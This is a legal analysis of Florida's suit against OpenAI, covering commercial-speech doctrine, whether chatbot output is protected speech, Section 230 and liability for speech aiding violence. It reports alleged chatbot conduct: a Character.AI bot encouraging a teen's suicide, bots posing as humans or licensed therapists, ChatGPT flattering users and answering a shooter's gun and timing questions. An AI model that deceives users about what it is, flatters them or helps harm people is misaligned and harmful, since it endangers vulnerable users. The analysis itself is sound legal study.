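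OpenAI could object under the First Amendment that the state is forcing it to speak. However, since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government has generally been able to require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what they sell. A notice that ChatGPT makes mistakes would easily qualify, but one about cognitive decline might not. In the main study the state cites, MIT Media Lab researchers found weaker brain connectivity in people who used AI to write essays, but said only that heavy reliance on AI "may contribute" to cognitive decline.

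### Misleading advertising and puffery

The state's position is strongest on advertising, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. The leading case is *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980), which concerned New York's ban on electric utilities promoting the use of electricity. The Supreme Court set out a four-step test. To be protected, the advertising must concern lawful activity and not be misleading. The government can then restrict it only if it has a substantial interest, the restriction directly advances that interest, and the restriction is no broader than necessary. The Court struck down New York's ban because it was broader than necessary. A state can punish a misleading advertisement without satisfying the last three steps, because the advertisement fails the first.

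The reasoning is that advertising deserves protection mainly because it informs buyers, and false advertising misinforms them. Companies can also check facts about their own products, and their wish to sell makes them unlikely to stop advertising for fear of a lawsuit. These reasons apply readily to OpenAI's marketing, but they also limit the remedy. If a statement is only potentially misleading, the state may have to accept a disclaimer instead of a ban.

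A boast is not misleading if it is puffery, which is praise so vague or exaggerated that no reasonable buyer would rely on it. In *Pizza Hut v. Papa John's* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery on its own. It became a factual claim when Papa John's used it alongside specific comparisons of sauce and dough, but Pizza Hut still lost because it had not shown that those claims affected what customers bought.

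Altman's description of a ChatGPT model as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" is probably puffery. OpenAI's claim that its ChatGPT agent "notably surpasses human performance" on realistic data science tasks is more precise and can be tested. But the state's main evidence of unreliability, a study in which chatbots made errors on about 45% of questions about world events, has little bearing on data science.

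### Reports, blog posts and testimony

Commercial speech can include statements that do not look like advertisements. In *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983), a condom manufacturer mailed pamphlets that discussed sexually transmitted disease as well as its own products. The Supreme Court held that the pamphlets were commercial speech because they were advertisements, referred to particular products and had an economic motive. None of those facts would have been enough alone. California's highest court went further in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002) and treated Nike's public defense of conditions in its factories as commercial speech. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed to review that ruling but dismissed the case without deciding it. The California ruling does not bind a Florida judge.

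By these standards, OpenAI's social media posts about ChatGPT are commercial, and so is a company blog post that introduces a new feature and lists its uses. The 2023 technical report on GPT-4 is harder to classify, since it describes a product but is written largely for researchers. Altman's 2024 essay predicting that AI would fix the climate and establish a space colony is probably not commercial, because it offers opinions about the future rather than facts about ChatGPT.

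Testimony to lawmakers is even less like advertising. TikTok told a Senate hearing that it had found no evidence of a "black out challenge" on its platform, and DeMarchi held that the plaintiffs could not base a misrepresentation claim on that answer. The First Amendment also protects the right to petition the government. Florida's lawyers do not base any count on testimony to Congress, and they would gain little by adding one.

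Whether the statements count as commercial speech affects how much the state must prove. FDUTPA forbids statements that are likely to mislead, even if the speaker believed them. That standard is acceptable for commercial speech but probably too low for a contribution to public debate. In *Illinois v. Telemarketing Associates* (2003), the Supreme Court allowed Illinois to sue fundraisers for fraud but stressed that the state had to prove the fundraisers knew their statements were false.

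In *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment allows prosecutors to use a defendant's words, even fully protected ones, to prove motive or intent. The state can therefore quote Altman's warnings about AI to show what he knew, without asking a court to punish him for them. But many of those warnings are about hypothetical future systems, so they are poor evidence of what he knew about ChatGPT and teenagers.

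### Two of OpenAI's safety statements

Of the statements the complaint challenges, OpenAI's post that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" is the most vulnerable. The words "by default" suggest that protections work without a parent doing anything. If the Florida Attorney General is right about the missing age checks and the optional parental controls, OpenAI could not reliably apply its teen protections to teenagers. OpenAI would point to its age-prediction tool, so the claim may depend on how well that tool works.

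The state also cites researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate who posed as teenagers. ChatGPT typically gave them a brief warning and then detailed plans for drug use, extreme diets or self-injury. The results date from August 2025, a month before OpenAI introduced parental controls. The complaint does not date OpenAI's post. If the post came later, the state will need newer tests.

Materiality, meaning whether a statement would matter to a consumer's decision, should be easy to prove, since a parent deciding whether to let a child use a chatbot cares whether it is safe. Section 230 should not apply, because OpenAI wrote the post itself and could comply by deleting it. Because the post names and promotes a product and serves OpenAI's commercial interests, the First Amendment does not protect it if it is misleading.

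OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" is much harder to attack, because the same passage defines safety as enabling AI's positive effects by reducing the negative ones, which is broad enough to cover almost anything the company does. The state's best evidence comes from Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team on controlling advanced AI and wrote when he left that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". The accusation is serious and Leike was in a position to know, but a company can neglect part of its mission, and he was giving his own judgment of OpenAI's priorities.

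The statement is also less material, since few people choose a chatbot for its maker's mission. It may not be commercial speech, because it appears on a page about OpenAI's approach to safety and concerns advanced AI in general. A judge could dismiss a claim based on this statement alone as puffery without deciding the First Amendment question.

The statement may still help the state as context. In the federal social media litigation, a judge held that an otherwise harmless generality can become actionable if the company knows facts that make it deceitful. The state would have to prove that OpenAI knew such facts when it made the statement.

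## Whether ChatGPT's answers count as protected speech

OpenAI's First Amendment defense to claims over ChatGPT's answers raises three questions: whether the answers are speech, whether they are OpenAI's speech, and whether users have a right to receive them. A court could say yes to one and no to another. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), for example, the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask for communist propaganda from abroad before the post office would deliver it. The Court relied on the recipients' rights, so it did not need to decide whether the foreign senders had any.

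OpenAI has to show that liability would violate its own constitutional rights or its users', since nobody seriously argues that ChatGPT has any. Even if it succeeds, the state can argue that a particular answer falls within an exception to First Amendment protection, such as incitement.

### *Moody v. NetChoice*

In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws that limited the ability of large social media companies to remove, demote or label posts. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, challenged both laws. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered.

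Justice Elena Kagan also wrote in the majority opinion that, under the First Amendment, a company is expressing something, much like a newspaper editor, when it combines other people's posts into a feed and leaves out those that break its own standards. She left open whether this is true of feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online".

Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined that opinion but wrote separately about software. In her view, if a company's managers decide to remove posts that support some position, and engineers write an algorithm to find them, the algorithm carries out a human choice. She thought the law "might be different" for an algorithm that shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like. She also asked whether a human being with First Amendment rights has made an expressive choice when a company asks an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and a large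 language model (LLM) determines what is hateful.

She did not answer her own questions, and no other justice joined her opinion. Her example also involved a model that deletes people's posts, whereas ChatGPT writes new text. Still, her questions are the closest thing to Supreme Court guidance on language models, and they became central to the first major ruling on a chatbot.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

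Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he started using Character A.I. in April 2023. The app lets people talk to chatbots, called Characters, that imitate fictional people, celebrities or professionals. Sewell mostly talked to Characters based on *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. Over the next few months he withdrew from his family and quit his basketball team. He wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without the Character he had fallen in love with. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed him with anxiety and a mood disorder.

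In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and told the Character that he could "come home" to her right now. The chatbot encouraged him, and he killed himself moments later.

His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. The founders had worked on an earlier chatbot model at Google, which rehired them in 2024. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. They argued mainly that the app was a service rather than a product, and that its output was speech users had a right to receive. Their motion to dismiss was the first in any of the chatbot suits, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. Garcia replied that the First Amendment does not protect predictive text, and that it would not protect output this harmful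 in any case, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025).

Conway let most of the case continue on May 21, 2025. She did not rule on Section 230, though secondary accounts disagree about this. Her order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025) never mentions the statute, and none of the arguments it attributes to the defendants relies on it. So neither side in Florida's case can cite *Garcia* as a precedent on Section 230.

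Conway first considered whether Character Technologies could assert its users' First Amendment rights. People usually cannot assert somebody else's rights in court, but sellers sometimes can. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the Supreme Court let a beer vendor challenge a law that stopped her from selling to young men but not young women. Conway thought Character Technologies was in a similar position because Garcia's suit would restrict what the company could distribute to its users.

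This allowed the company to make the argument but did not mean the argument was right. Conway's order refers to a "purported" right of users to receive the chatbots' speech, and she required the defendants to show that the output was speech. An Associated Press report carried by the Free Speech Center overstates the order by saying she found that users have this right.

Conway thought the defendants had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech" and had relied on comparisons with video games and social media without developing them. The Supreme Court protected video games in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) because games communicate ideas through characters, dialogue, plot and music. Conway wanted to know how a chatbot's output resembles those games. She thought it was more like the language model in Barrett's hypothetical, and wrote that she was "not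 prepared" to hold that it was speech at this stage.

Conway therefore postponed the question, citing another judge's refusal to dismiss claims on an unsettled issue while a case was "in its infancy". Garcia's lawyers went much further than Conway in Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), which stated that the outputs "are not protected speech" because they lack human intention. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) described the ruling more accurately, complaining that under it the answer to the title's question "might be no".

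Conway's reasoning is thin. She wrote that speech communicates ideas and can have a message even when the message is unclear. Most chatbot conversations seem to meet that standard. Much of her criticism addressed the defendants' briefs, so OpenAI now knows what such a brief has to explain.

### Conway's other rulings

Several of Conway's other rulings may help the state more than her hesitation about speech does, because in them she applied Florida law to claims like those in the Attorney General's complaint.

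Conway noted that courts generally do not treat words and ideas as products. But in *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), a Florida trial judge had held that Lyft's app was a product when a pedestrian blamed its design for distracting a driver. Conway likewise treated Character A.I. as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included missing age checks, no way to report problems or block indecent content, and Characters with human mannerisms, such as stuttering. The conversations themselves may have harmed Sewell, but Conway thought the app's design had made them possible.

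This is encouraging for Counts VII and VIII, Florida's product liability claims, but it doesn't go as far as the Tech Justice Law Project's statement that the model "is a product". The mannerisms are a difficult example because a chatbot's stutter consists of words on a screen. If a judge counts that as design, Florida can plausibly argue that ChatGPT's use of "I" and emotional language is also design. OpenAI would say that an author's choice of voice is part of the expression.

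Conway also upheld Garcia's FDUTPA claim. Many Characters allegedly insisted that they were real people, and some presented themselves as licensed therapists. Garcia had to describe the deception in detail because federal courts apply a stricter pleading rule to claims that resemble fraud. Conway was satisfied that Sewell believed the Characters were real, although Garcia had not specifically alleged that he believed the therapists were licensed. In Count III of its complaint, Florida also objects to ChatGPT's humanlike manner, but speaking in the first person is a much milder deception than claiming to be human.

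The negligence claim survived because Garcia alleged that the companies had released an app that created a foreseeable risk they could control. Conway also allowed claims for failure to warn, unjust enrichment and violation of a Florida law on sexual communications with minors. She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, because the conduct Garcia alleged was not outrageous enough and was directed at her son rather than at her.

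Google stayed in the case because it allegedly supplied the underlying technology and knew from its own research that such chatbots were dangerous. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, points out that Conway could not consider evidence of any steps Google took after that research. OpenAI would face the same limit if it used a motion to dismiss to answer Florida's allegations about what it knew.

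The founders argued that a Florida court had no jurisdiction over them, an issue relevant to Altman, who also lives outside Florida. Conway refused to dismiss them for now, gave Garcia 90 days to gather evidence on whether the founders and their company were effectively the same, and let the founders renew the argument afterward.

### The attempted appeal and the settlement

Character Technologies had no automatic right to appeal at this stage, as FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains, so it asked Conway to certify an immediate appeal. Federal law allows this when a case depends on a disputed question of law and an early answer could end the case sooner.

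FIRE, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, supported the request in June 2025. It argued that the first rulings about a new technology tend to last, and gave *Zeran* as its example.

The parties announced a settlement on January 7, 2026, before any appeals court had ruled on whether the output was speech. *Garcia* therefore remains one trial judge's preliminary ruling, and other judges, even in Conway's court, are free to disagree with it.

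### Whether the answers are OpenAI's expression

FIRE's brief (2025) makes a fuller case for protection than the one Conway rejected. FIRE argues that arranging words to convey an intelligible message is about as clear an example of speech as there is. In its view, developers express themselves by choosing training material, rewarding some kinds of answer and correcting others, and users add their own expression through their prompts. FIRE also cites appeals court decisions, including one on tattooing, that protect the process of creating speech as well as the result. Without that protection, the government could avoid the First Amendment by regulating writing instead of books.

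FIRE objects in particular to Conway's use of Barrett's opinion. Barrett wrote only for herself and said only that the law "might" differ. FIRE also thinks the image of handing over the reins is misleading, because people train a language model to judge content the way they want. On that view, the model carries out human choices just as the simpler algorithm does.

The opposing argument is that choosing how a model should generally behave is different from choosing what it tells a particular user. Law professor Peter Salib argued in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that when a model produces text, nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating, because the company does not know what the text will be and the user learns what it says only by reading it.

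Florida's allegations give some support to the argument that ChatGPT's answers aren't OpenAI's own speech. Nobody at OpenAI decided what ChatGPT would tell Allan Brooks about his mathematical theory. OpenAI has also called some of GPT-4o's answers disingenuous, so it can't easily claim them as its own message. Its policies on violence and self-harm better reflect its views, but the state is suing mainly over answers that those policies should have prevented.

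However, OpenAI does not need to show that it agreed with every answer. In *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995), the Supreme Court protected a parade's organizers even though they had been fairly lenient about who could march, holding that protection does not depend on a "narrow, succinctly articulable message". But the organizers at least knew which groups they were admitting, while OpenAI does not see an answer before the user does.

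FIRE also argues that if a chatbot's output is not speech, it cannot be defamatory, which would leave the libel suits against AI companies without a basis. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because libel depends on whether a defendant published a false statement of fact that injured someone's reputation, while First Amendment protection depends on whether liability restricts a person's freedom to speak or listen. A judge could decide that ChatGPT's answers contain false statements without deciding that OpenAI was expressing itself through them.

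FIRE's examples of censorship are harder to answer. If AI output had no protection, a legislature could forbid chatbots to criticize officials or order them to leave the Tuskegee Airmen out of military history. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, likewise argues that treating AI output as speech is clearly better than letting the government decide what answers an AI may give. This is a strong reason for some protection, but it doesn't show that the protection has to belong to the developer, since readers also have an interest in preventing such laws.

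### *Meta v. Bonta*

The most detailed recent ruling on expression by software concerns California's restrictions on social media feeds for minors. The law generally requires a parent's consent before a platform can use information about a child to choose which posts to show. An earlier challenge, *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, failed to block this part of the law. Writing for the Ninth Circuit in that case, Nelson (2025) placed feeds on a spectrum from those that express a platform's own message to those that reflect users' preferences. Meta, Google and TikTok then filed separate suits with evidence about how their systems work.

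Davila (2026), in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, divided those systems into two stages. First, a platform removes or demotes posts that break its rules. Then software ranks the rest by predicting, for example, how likely a user is to "like" a video or watch it to the end. Davila considered the first stage expressive because people wrote the rules and made moral judgments about hate speech or nudity. He did not consider the second stage expressive, because showing a user a series of cat videos does not mean that anyone running the company thinks cats are good.

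The companies replied that their employees had designed the ranking systems and chosen their goals. Davila answered that the companies had decided to show people whatever was interesting, but had left the software to work out what that was from each user's habits.

Florida could similarly argue that OpenAI sets general goals and a model calculates which words should come next, without anyone at the company choosing them. The comparison is especially strong for flattery, since ChatGPT allegedly reflected users' own beliefs back to them. OpenAI could respond that its rules on what ChatGPT should refuse resemble the community standards that Davila found expressive.

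A more basic difference is that ChatGPT's answers are themselves sentences that convey ideas. In *Bonta*, everyone accepted that the videos were speech, and the dispute was over whether ranking them added any expression by the platform. A judge could therefore agree with everything Davila wrote about feeds and still hold that ChatGPT's answers are speech.

The ruling is also preliminary, and Davila acknowledged that further evidence could change the result. On August 21 he refused to block the law during the companies' appeal, finding that they had not shown irreparable harm (MLex, *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law*, 2026). In September the companies asked the Ninth Circuit to stop enforcement (MediaPost, *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations*, 2026). California's attorney general responded in October, defending the law as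 a protection against habit-forming feeds (MediaPost, *California To Court*, 2026). No decision on the appeal has been reported.

### Users' right to receive the answers

OpenAI may not need to prove that ChatGPT's answers express the company's views. The Supreme Court has protected readers' own First Amendment rights since at least *Lamont*. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), it held that a state could not punish a man for having obscene films at home, partly because the Constitution protects the right to receive information and ideas. In *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy v. Virginia Citizens Consumer Council* (1976), consumers successfully challenged a ban on advertising prescription drug prices.

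This theory fits ChatGPT well. Someone who asks how a handgun works has the same interest in an accurate answer whether it comes from a manual or a model. Phoenix Ikner is an unsympathetic example, but hunters, novelists and everyone else who asks the same question would also have this right. If liability for his conversation led OpenAI to refuse such questions generally, all of them would lose access to ChatGPT's answer.

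The state could argue that readers have no right to receive text with no speaker behind it, since the Supreme Court said in *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy* that freedom of speech "presupposes a willing speaker". But the readers' right in *Lamont* did not depend on the senders having constitutional rights, and OpenAI is willing to supply the answers. To accept the state's argument, a court would have to hold that the readers' right requires a human author, which the Supreme Court has never decided.

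The other response is that people can get the information elsewhere. In *Bonta*, Davila rejected a version of the users' argument because minors could still search for any video. ChatGPT's users can similarly look up a gun manual. This response works for facts that are easy to find, but not for an explanation that ChatGPT writes to answer someone's particular question. The government also can't normally suppress a book because another one on the same subject is available.

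A higher court is therefore more likely than not to treat most of ChatGPT's answers as speech, at least for the sake of their readers. OpenAI could still be liable for some answers, but the state would have to justify punishing them under First Amendment rules.

### *Anderson v. TikTok* and the conflict with Section 230

The choice between these theories also affects OpenAI's Section 230 defense. If OpenAI argues that ChatGPT's answers are its own expression, it seems to admit that nobody else provided them.

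The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, relied on this kind of reasoning in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson died after imitating a "Blackout Challenge" video that TikTok's algorithm had recommended to her. A trial judge dismissed her mother's suit under Section 230, but the Third Circuit revived it. The court reasoned that if curating posts is a platform's own expressive activity under *Moody*, TikTok's recommendations were its own speech, which Section 230 does not cover. It suggested the result might have been different if Nylah had found the video by searching for it.

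A serious objection to *Anderson* is that the First Amendment can protect a service's choice to publish what someone else wrote, while Section 230 protects the service from liability for the contents. A newspaper editor who prints a reader's letter makes an expressive choice, but the reader still wrote the letter. The Fourth Circuit, which decided *Zeran*, applied Section 230 to Facebook's recommendation algorithm in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025). A Florida state judge has good reason to prefer that approach, because *Doe v. America Online* follows *Zeran*.

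OpenAI gains little from this objection, though, because it depends on separating the choice to publish content from the content itself, and ChatGPT usually writes the content. Even a judge who thinks *Anderson* was wrong about TikTok could hold that a company that claims the words themselves as its own speech has provided them.

TikTok lost Section 230 protection in *Anderson* because the court found that its recommendations were expression, and lost its First Amendment argument in *Bonta* because another court found that they were not. But Crowell notes that if an algorithm only mirrors users' content, as Davila held, it should qualify for Section 230. A feed that doesn't qualify for one defense would then tend to qualify for the other.

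A court could reject both defenses without contradicting itself. Section 230 depends on who was responsible for creating the information, while the First Amendment depends on whether someone was expressing or receiving ideas. The maker of a talking smoke alarm is responsible for the words it plays, but few judges would treat a false alarm as the maker's opinion. Florida can argue that OpenAI is likewise responsible for creating ChatGPT's answers but doesn't express anything through them.

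The state would have to make that argument carefully. FIRE used Garcia's own complaint against her because it called the chatbot's messages the defendants' "words" and what the defendants "said to Sewell". If Florida's lawyers describe ChatGPT's answers as things OpenAI told its users, OpenAI can quote that description when it argues that the answers are speech.

### Pleading both defenses

Florida's rules of civil procedure let a defendant plead as many defenses as it has, even if they are inconsistent. OpenAI can therefore argue that other people provided ChatGPT's answers and, if the judge disagrees, that the answers are OpenAI's own protected speech. The judge could not treat the second argument as an admission that defeats the first. OpenAI would lose little besides some credibility by making both arguments in a motion to dismiss.

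The two defenses become harder to combine later in the case because they depend on the same facts. To prove that the answers are its expression, OpenAI would want engineers to explain how they selected data, wrote instructions and rewarded the answers they preferred. The state could use that testimony to show that OpenAI was responsible "in part" for creating the answers, which would defeat the Section 230 defense. Testimony that ChatGPT merely repeats public sources would help the Section 230 defense but weaken OpenAI's claim of authorship.

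OpenAI could avoid most of this conflict by relying on users' rights, because it could argue that people have a right to read ChatGPT's answers without saying whose words they are. According to FIRE, Character Technologies raised only its users' rights in *Garcia*, but FIRE does not suggest that the company did so to preserve a Section 230 defense.

OpenAI could also use different defenses for different kinds of answers. When ChatGPT quotes a web page, the company can rely on Section 230 and on the First Amendment rights of booksellers and others who distribute other people's work. When ChatGPT composes something new, as it allegedly did for Brooks, Section 230 is such a weak defense that OpenAI would lose very little by claiming the words as its own speech.

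## When speech that helps violence or self-harm can bring liability

If a court holds that ChatGPT's answers are protected speech, Florida could still win on claims that depend on those answers, but it would generally have to show that the answers fit an exception the Supreme Court already recognizes. Arguing that the answers did more harm than good would not be enough. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), the Court struck down a federal ban on commercial depictions of animal cruelty and refused to create new exceptions by weighing the value of speech against its harms.

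The exceptions for dangerous speech mostly depend on what the speaker intended or knew. They are hard to apply to a chatbot because the law does not recognize ChatGPT as having intentions, and no OpenAI employee took part in the conversations. The private suits over the Florida State University shooting are a good test because the plaintiffs have quoted some of the chat logs and OpenAI has responded in court.

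### What Phoenix Ikner asked

Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba died in the shooting, sued OpenAI in federal court in Tallahassee on May 10, 2026. Elizabeth Mall, a bystander injured in the attack, filed a *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) on July 14, and Madison Askins filed a similar *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*. *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (Sutton, 2026) reported that a fourth plaintiff, Reese Gourley, sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in August. Ikner had pleaded not guilty to murder by the time Joshi sued, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*.

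Joshi's complaint describes hundreds of chats over several months. Many were about homework, exercise or dating. Ikner also told ChatGPT that he was lonely and depressed and that people had bullied him, and it suggested a therapist. When he asked about suicide, it mostly gave him statistics and referred him to a hotline only twice. He discussed Nazism, political violence and earlier school shootings. He uploaded photographs of his stepmother's guns, and ChatGPT identified them and answered questions about how they worked and how deadly they were.

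When Ikner asked about the student union, ChatGPT mentioned weekday lunchtimes first, then Friday evenings. The shooting started just before noon on a Thursday. Earlier that day, Ikner allegedly asked what would happen if there were a mass shooting at the university, and then what would happen to the shooter. ChatGPT described the likely news coverage, vigils and political reaction, then the criminal process. Joshi alleges that ChatGPT never passed the conversation to a human reviewer.

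Joshi argues that the chats as a whole would have led "any thinking human" to conclude that Ikner was planning an attack. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) argues that ChatGPT gave neutral information in reply to questions "not obviously asked with murderous intent". That is fair for most of the questions individually, since students ask when a building is busy and gun owners ask how guns work. It is less convincing for the whole sequence, especially the last day. But in the exchanges Joshi quotes, Ikner never tells ChatGPT what he is about to do, which weakens her case under nearly every exception.

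### Incitement

In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court threw out the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who talked at a filmed rally about possible "revengeance" against the government. It held that a state can punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the speaker means to produce imminent lawless action and the speech is likely to produce it. The Court applied the rule strictly in *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), finding that an antiwar protester who shouted that the crowd would take the street later was not advocating imminent action.

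The same rule limits civil suits. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), white merchants in Mississippi had won damages from the organizers of a boycott, one of whom had threatened to break the necks of people who shopped at the merchants' stores. The Supreme Court reversed the award. The speeches were emotional and some violence followed, but mostly weeks or months later.

Imminence is usually the hardest requirement of incitement to meet when someone blames a book or film for a crime. Joshi's case is unusual because some of the chats took place on the day of the shooting, one of them allegedly just before Ikner got out of his car. But incitement also requires advocacy. Joshi alleges that ChatGPT helped convince Ikner that violence can be necessary to bring about change, yet the answers she quotes describe guns, crowds and news coverage without recommending an attack. Even on a motion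 to dismiss, a judge need not accept a conclusion that the quoted facts do not support.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said ChatGPT "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity", according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Lawsuit blames ChatGPT maker OpenAI for bot helping plan a mass shooting*. Even if the full logs contain something worse, Joshi would have to show that OpenAI intended it. Incitement is therefore a poor basis for liability over the shooting.

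### Speech that is part of a crime

The exception for speech integral to criminal conduct fits better. It comes from *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949), in which a union of ice peddlers picketed a wholesaler to make it stop selling to nonunion peddlers. Agreeing to this would have violated Missouri's law on restraint of trade. The Supreme Court upheld an order against the picketing because people can't escape a valid criminal law just by using words to carry out the crime.

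This exception can apply to speech that only states facts and advocates nothing. For example, the Constitution does not protect a lookout who tells a burglar that the owners have left. Attorney General Uthmeier used similar reasoning when he announced the criminal investigation of OpenAI. He said that in Florida anyone who "aids, abets or counsels" a crime is as guilty as the person who commits it, so a human who had given ChatGPT's answers would face a murder charge, according to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role*.

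It is doubtful that even a human would be criminally liable for helping with a crime he didn't intend. Florida's standard jury instruction requires the helper to have "a conscious intent that the criminal act be done". A burglar's lookout meets that requirement because he wants the burglary to succeed, but a stranger who truthfully tells the burglar when the house is empty, without knowing why he asked, does not. In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a federal law against encouraging illegal immigration by reading it to cover only people who intend to bring about or assist a specific unlawful act.

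The leading case on written instructions is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997). In 1993 a contract killer in Maryland murdered a woman, her disabled son and the boy's nurse, following advice from *Hit Man*, a murder manual that Paladin published. The victims' relatives sued Paladin. For the purposes of its motion, Paladin conceded that it had intended criminals to use the book and that the book had helped the killer, but it argued that the First Amendment protected it anyway.

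The Fourth Circuit disagreed and let the suit continue. It ruled that a state can hold a publisher liable for deliberately helping murderers, and it thought a jury could have inferred that intent from the book's contents and marketing even without the concession. But it warned that the First Amendment may sometimes bar liability based on "mere foreseeability or knowledge" that someone could misuse information. Paladin later settled.

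*Paladin* helps the plaintiffs by showing that factual instructions are not always protected, but it also shows how much they would have to prove. A manual for contract killers has one obvious audience, while ChatGPT answers questions about almost everything. OpenAI will not concede that it wanted to help Ikner, and neither Joshi nor the state seems to claim that it did. They accuse OpenAI of pursuing growth and revenue without caring enough about the danger, which is a different mental state from wanting to help Ikner.

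Courts have occasionally allowed liability for speech based on what the speaker knew, without a criminal purpose. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government prohibit people from training groups they knew were designated terrorist organizations, even in peaceful skills such as petitioning the United Nations. The Court relied heavily on national security, and the speakers knew exactly whom they were helping. In Florida's suit, the closest equivalent would be evidence that OpenAI knew who Ikner was and what he was planning.

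### Whether recklessness is enough

The plaintiffs have a better chance if the First Amendment requires only recklessness, which means consciously disregarding a substantial risk. The Supreme Court adopted that standard for threats in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023). Billy Counterman had sent a singer hundreds of Facebook messages, some of which terrified her, and a Colorado court convicted him of stalking without deciding whether he understood how she would take them. The Supreme Court held that the state had to prove at least that he knew she might take them as threats of violence and sent them anyway.

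Justice Elena Kagan explained that a mental-state requirement protects lawful speech by giving speakers some room for error. How much room depends on the kind of speech. She kept the stricter rule for incitement because it is close to political advocacy, and thought recklessness was enough for threats.

*Counterman* did not decide which standard applies to accurate information that helps someone commit a crime. The plaintiffs can argue that answers about guns and crowds are at least as far from political advocacy as threats are. OpenAI can respond that threats have little value, while nearly everyone who asks how a gun works has a lawful reason. *Hansen* and *Paladin* support OpenAI here because both involved helping with crimes and emphasized intent.

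The Eleventh Circuit has allowed liability for as little as a limited form of negligence, in a decision that binds the federal court in Tallahassee. In *Braun v. Soldier of Fortune Magazine* (1992), the sons of a murdered Georgia businessman sued a magazine that had printed an advertisement in which the killer offered himself as a "gun for hire" and said he would consider all jobs. The court upheld an award of more than $4 million, holding that the First Amendment allows a publisher to be held liable if a substantial danger to the public is apparent from the advertisement itself, without any investigation.

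*Braun* is probably the plaintiffs' best precedent, but it involved advertising, which gets less protection than other speech. The magazine's advertisement was also alarming by itself, while Ikner's prompts became alarming mostly in combination. The plaintiffs would have to persuade a judge that a company whose software retains parts of earlier chats should consider those chats together.

The choice of standard could decide much of Florida's suit. If the First Amendment requires a criminal purpose, the state probably cannot recover for the Ikner conversations under any count. If recklessness is enough, Count VI has a chance because it alleges that OpenAI consciously disregarded an exceptional danger, but the ordinary negligence alleged in Count V would not be sufficient. The strict liability counts require no fault, so they would be even harder to defend as claims over ChatGPT's answers,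 and the state would need the judge to treat them as claims about design.

To prove recklessness, the plaintiffs can cite OpenAI's 2023 warning that GPT-4 might give advice on committing crimes. Mall also quotes the company's admission that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions", but OpenAI published that statement in August 2025, four months after the shooting, so it is weak evidence of what the company knew in April. The more basic problem is that OpenAI could know that some user might someday misuse ChatGPT, as any publisher of a gun manual knows about its readers, without knowing that this user was dangerous.

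The plaintiffs might try to close that gap by arguing that OpenAI knew whatever its software had processed. *Bouck* offers some support, since Judge Seeborg did not excuse Meta for using software instead of people to review advertisements. But reviewing an advertisement involves deciding whether to accept it, while ChatGPT stores and answers messages without anyone having asked whether the user is a threat. Treating those messages as corporate knowledge would mean that OpenAI knows nearly everything its users have typed.

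Other plaintiffs have stronger facts. One suit, described by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), alleges that OpenAI's safety systems deactivated a user's account but the company still let him use ChatGPT, which encouraged his death threats. Relatives of victims of a mass shooting in British Columbia accuse OpenAI of ignoring the shooter's troubling chats. Miller (2026), in *US suits against OpenAI over Canada mass shooting face First Amendment hurdle*, suggested that those cases could settle whether chatbot conversations are protected speech. They may be dismissed before then, because OpenAI told a California court in September that any legal action belongs in British Columbia, according to Proctor (2026), in *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*.

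### OpenAI's argument and the publisher cases

According to Law360, OpenAI stressed in its September motion in the university shooting litigation that it could not have known Ikner's plans, and in its October motion it relied on the information being factual. Joshi replies, in Law360's summary, that the First Amendment cannot shield the company's conduct.

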